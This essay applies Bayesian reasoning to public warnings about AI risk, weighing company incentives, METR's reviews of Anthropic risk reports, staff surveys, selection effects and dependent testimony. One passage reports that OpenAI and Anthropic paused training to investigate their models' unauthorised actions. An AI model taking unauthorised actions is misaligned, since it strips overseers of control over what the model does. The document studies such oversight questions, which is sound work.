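| 80% | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A critic who calls the warning marketing is arguing for a lower row in the table. If the critic is completely right, the company would have issued the warning whether or not it was true. The reader should then return to 20 per cent rather than drop to zero, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety.

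To push the probability below 20 per cent, the critic would have to show that companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. That could be true if companies with really dangerous products kept quiet about them. But even if companies with harmless products gave warnings 95 per cent of the time, the probability would fall only to 17 per cent.

With the original figures, a company's silence would also be evidence, lowering the odds to 1 to 12, or a probability of about 8 per cent. If companies would warn 80 per cent of the time whatever the truth, silence would leave the odds unchanged. So a critic who thinks companies warn whatever the truth can't also be reassured when one stays silent.

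Which row to use depends on the claim, since a company selling shares has more to gain from exaggerating claims 1 and 2 than claim 5. The second figure must also cover honest mistakes, because a company that is proven sincere, and not just marketing, can still be wrong.

### Warnings that cost something

People are more likely to mean what they say if they give up or risk something to say it. Coxon left Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares. Hubinger and Marks backed the warning while still employed there, which was unusual (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). They probably risked less than it seems, since staff at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that their leaders encourage such discussions.

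Coxon also denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". The denial required no sacrifice, and someone performing a stunt would have said the same, so the resignation is better evidence. The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reproduces much of Coxon's thread, including the claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If so, the public warnings are milder than the beliefs behind them, the opposite of what we would expect from marketing. But outsiders have only Coxon's account of those conversations.

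The usual reply is that people who give something up to issue a warning can also gain from it. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Nothing suggests that Coxon resigned for the attention, but an audience of that size is valuable to anyone who wants to campaign, write or raise money. A company that asks for limits on its own product also looks responsible, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible AI company.

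A company gives up little by asking for limits until somebody imposes them, and perhaps little even then if they also bind its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call to slow down, The Indian Express reports, but their support did not oblige them to do anything. Companies' actions are better evidence. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, which is a real sacrifice. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

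Even a perfect signal shows only that the speaker is sincere. Suppose Coxon's resignation leaves no doubt that Coxon believes the warning. The reader still has to ask how likely a researcher in Coxon's position would be to believe it if it were false. If that probability is 30 per cent, and it would be 60 per cent if the warning were true, the likelihood ratio is 2. Only better reasons, not a greater sacrifice by Coxon, can raise that ratio.

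### An interest in reassurance

A company that wants to keep training models also has a motive to say they are safe. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

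Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

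The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs to a decision about the model's danger level, and a heading above the key question mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a less reassuring answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

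METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But even honest follow-up can distort a result if it goes to only one side. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them whether they had.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. So an interested party had made a poor argument for a conclusion that was probably true. Likewise, a company that exaggerates a danger may still be right that the danger exists.

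Anthropic's next report raised a similar problem. As Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had drawn a line at the point where AI's help lets it make two years of progress in one, and planned to have much stronger security and monitoring in place by then. It therefore had a reason to find itself below the line, and its public report in August said it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. The private version called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

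In its November review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic simply exaggerated whatever made its AI look powerful, it would have rounded its figure up.

### The evaluators' own position

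METR has interests too. It says on its website that donations fund it and that it accepts no payment from the companies for its assessments, but that they give it access to their models and free use of them. It needs their goodwill to keep that access, which could make it lenient. Donors who fear AI might prefer alarming results. These pressures push in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

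The terms of access matter as much as the funding. Anthropic had the right to veto both the May review and an October one by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it removed nothing from either. A veto could hide bad news, since readers would see only the reviews the company allowed. Anthropic reduced this danger in the spring by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. It also let METR publish a review that embarrassed the company. An evaluator that has called a company's evidence inadequate is more believable when it later calls something sound.

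### Who takes which job

People choose their work partly because of what they already believe, so safety research attracts people who worry about AI, while building it attracts those who are hopeful. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 young researchers think AI is very dangerous. If 500 of them take jobs in safety, along with 100 of the other 9,000, then 83 per cent of the people on safety teams will be worried, compared with 10 per cent of the original group. A poll of those teams would mostly reflect who joined them, and would be almost no evidence of how dangerous AI is.

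The same sorting may explain part of the gap between companies and universities. Participants at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. These moves raise the proportion of believers at the companies and lower it at the universities, even if nobody changes their mind. Participants also described pressures in each place. A professor said that academic culture treats people who don't criticise as not knowing enough, and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed the subject. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and gain by overpromising.

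However, company researchers may also be more convinced because they have seen more evidence. One said that colleagues remembered the objections from two and four years earlier and had watched them turn out to be false. Marks's statement that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" fits both explanations. Senior staff see more of the evidence, but Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a more safety-minded company, so some of the most senior people there were worried from the beginning.

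The most informative opinions therefore come from people whose jobs would lead us to expect the opposite. Coxon trained models and did not work on safety, so selection explains Coxon's warning less well than Hubinger's. A safety researcher who concluded that the danger was small, and their own job less important than they had thought, would deserve the same extra attention. It would also help to know how often people change their minds after joining a company, and in which direction.

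### When more voices add nothing

In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Their signatures may amount to fewer than 1,300 separate pieces of evidence, because some signers may have taken their views from others. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, even if there are thousands of them.

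Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one person has warned of a danger, a second person's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees, if the danger is real) ÷ P(second agrees, if it is not),

where both probabilities take the first warning as given. In the example above, one warning raised the odds from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2. A second person who judges independently, and is just as reliable, raises them to 1 to 1. A follower who agrees 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger is real multiplies them by one, so they stay where they were. The follower need not be slavish. Someone who agrees only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing, provided that the 40 per cent doesn't depend on the truth.

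Most people fall somewhere in between. If the second person would agree 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, their agreement raises the odds that it's real to 3 to 4, or a 43 per cent chance. Agreement raises the odds only if the second person could have caught the first one's mistake, either by looking at separate evidence or by examining the first person's reasons critically.

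Treating the signatures as independent would greatly overstate their weight. If each one multiplied the odds of danger by only 1.01, 1,300 of them would multiply the odds by more than 400,000, which is too much weight to give any letter. The signers work for a few companies, read many of the same papers and talk to one another. Goldman notes that even two people who have never met can be dependent if both have learned from the same third person.

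The discount applies to sceptics too. If a hundred columnists think AI is a normal technology because Narayanan and Kapoor persuaded them, their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgments would be. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up is more independent of Coxon's warning than Hubinger's endorsement was, because METR examined the company's records and had not expected a large effect.

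A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. For example, Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, they would not be more credible, given how each group forms its beliefs.

### What public scepticism is good evidence about

Ordinary people are the best witnesses to their own experience. They know whether they trust AI companies, whether a chatbot helps them at work and whether customer service has got worse. (They can still misjudge the details, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did when they thought AI had saved them time.) About three-quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is good evidence that those leaders, even if they are all honest, can't expect people to accept a risk on their word.

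O'Donovan and colleagues say social research has found flaws in blaming public mistrust of new technology on ignorance, as scientists and officials have often done. In their comparison, AI researchers and the British public most often picked the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Both groups may have been influenced by the same news reports, but the public's choices show little sign of ignorance about the subject.

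Everyday experience is much poorer evidence about the most capable models. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) described a report that improvements in OpenAI's models no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, since older models could already answer the average question. The year's greatest advances were in coding agents, which most people, including most journalists and policymakers, never used. A year later the gap is wider in one respect, because Rodriguez notes that Anthropic has three internal models better than anything the public has seen. Mowshowitz adds that anyone looking only at the public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

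A person who asks a chatbot for recipes would have had nearly the same experience this year whether progress inside Anthropic had doubled or stopped. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of that experience is close to one, so the person's doubts about claims 1 and 2 should carry little weight. The fears of somebody who has seen only frightening headlines should carry little weight for the same reason.

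### When the key evidence is secret

When a report is missing evidence, readers should first check what the evaluator says about the gaps. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the four participating companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR's November report on Anthropic may look equally authoritative, but most of its key evidence was removed, so readers have to take much more of it on trust.

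An evaluator can test a model without checking the thing people care about. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 before its release but could not verify that the final version of the model's safeguards worked, so the public had only OpenAI's word for that.

Anthropic's decision to withhold evidence reveals little by itself, because a company might do so either out of a sincere fear of speeding up its rivals or because its case was weak. Seeing the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

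It also helps to ask whether knowing what Anthropic removed would change any decision. Someone who thinks mandatory reporting is justified even at a 0.1 per cent risk doesn't need to know, and reporting might reveal some of it. Someone deciding whether to support a long pause has much more reason to insist on seeing it, or at least on a second opinion. Chan and Huamani report that Amodei and Altman have both said they favour giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Two teams with that access could write down their conclusions before comparing them, so that the second team's would count as independent evidence.

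Evaluators who can't show their evidence can still make predictions that anyone can check. METR has already done something like this. According to Infobae, it saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously obstruct further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. If progress at Anthropic has stalled by the autumn of 2027, readers will have a reason to put less trust in METR's reading of secret evidence.
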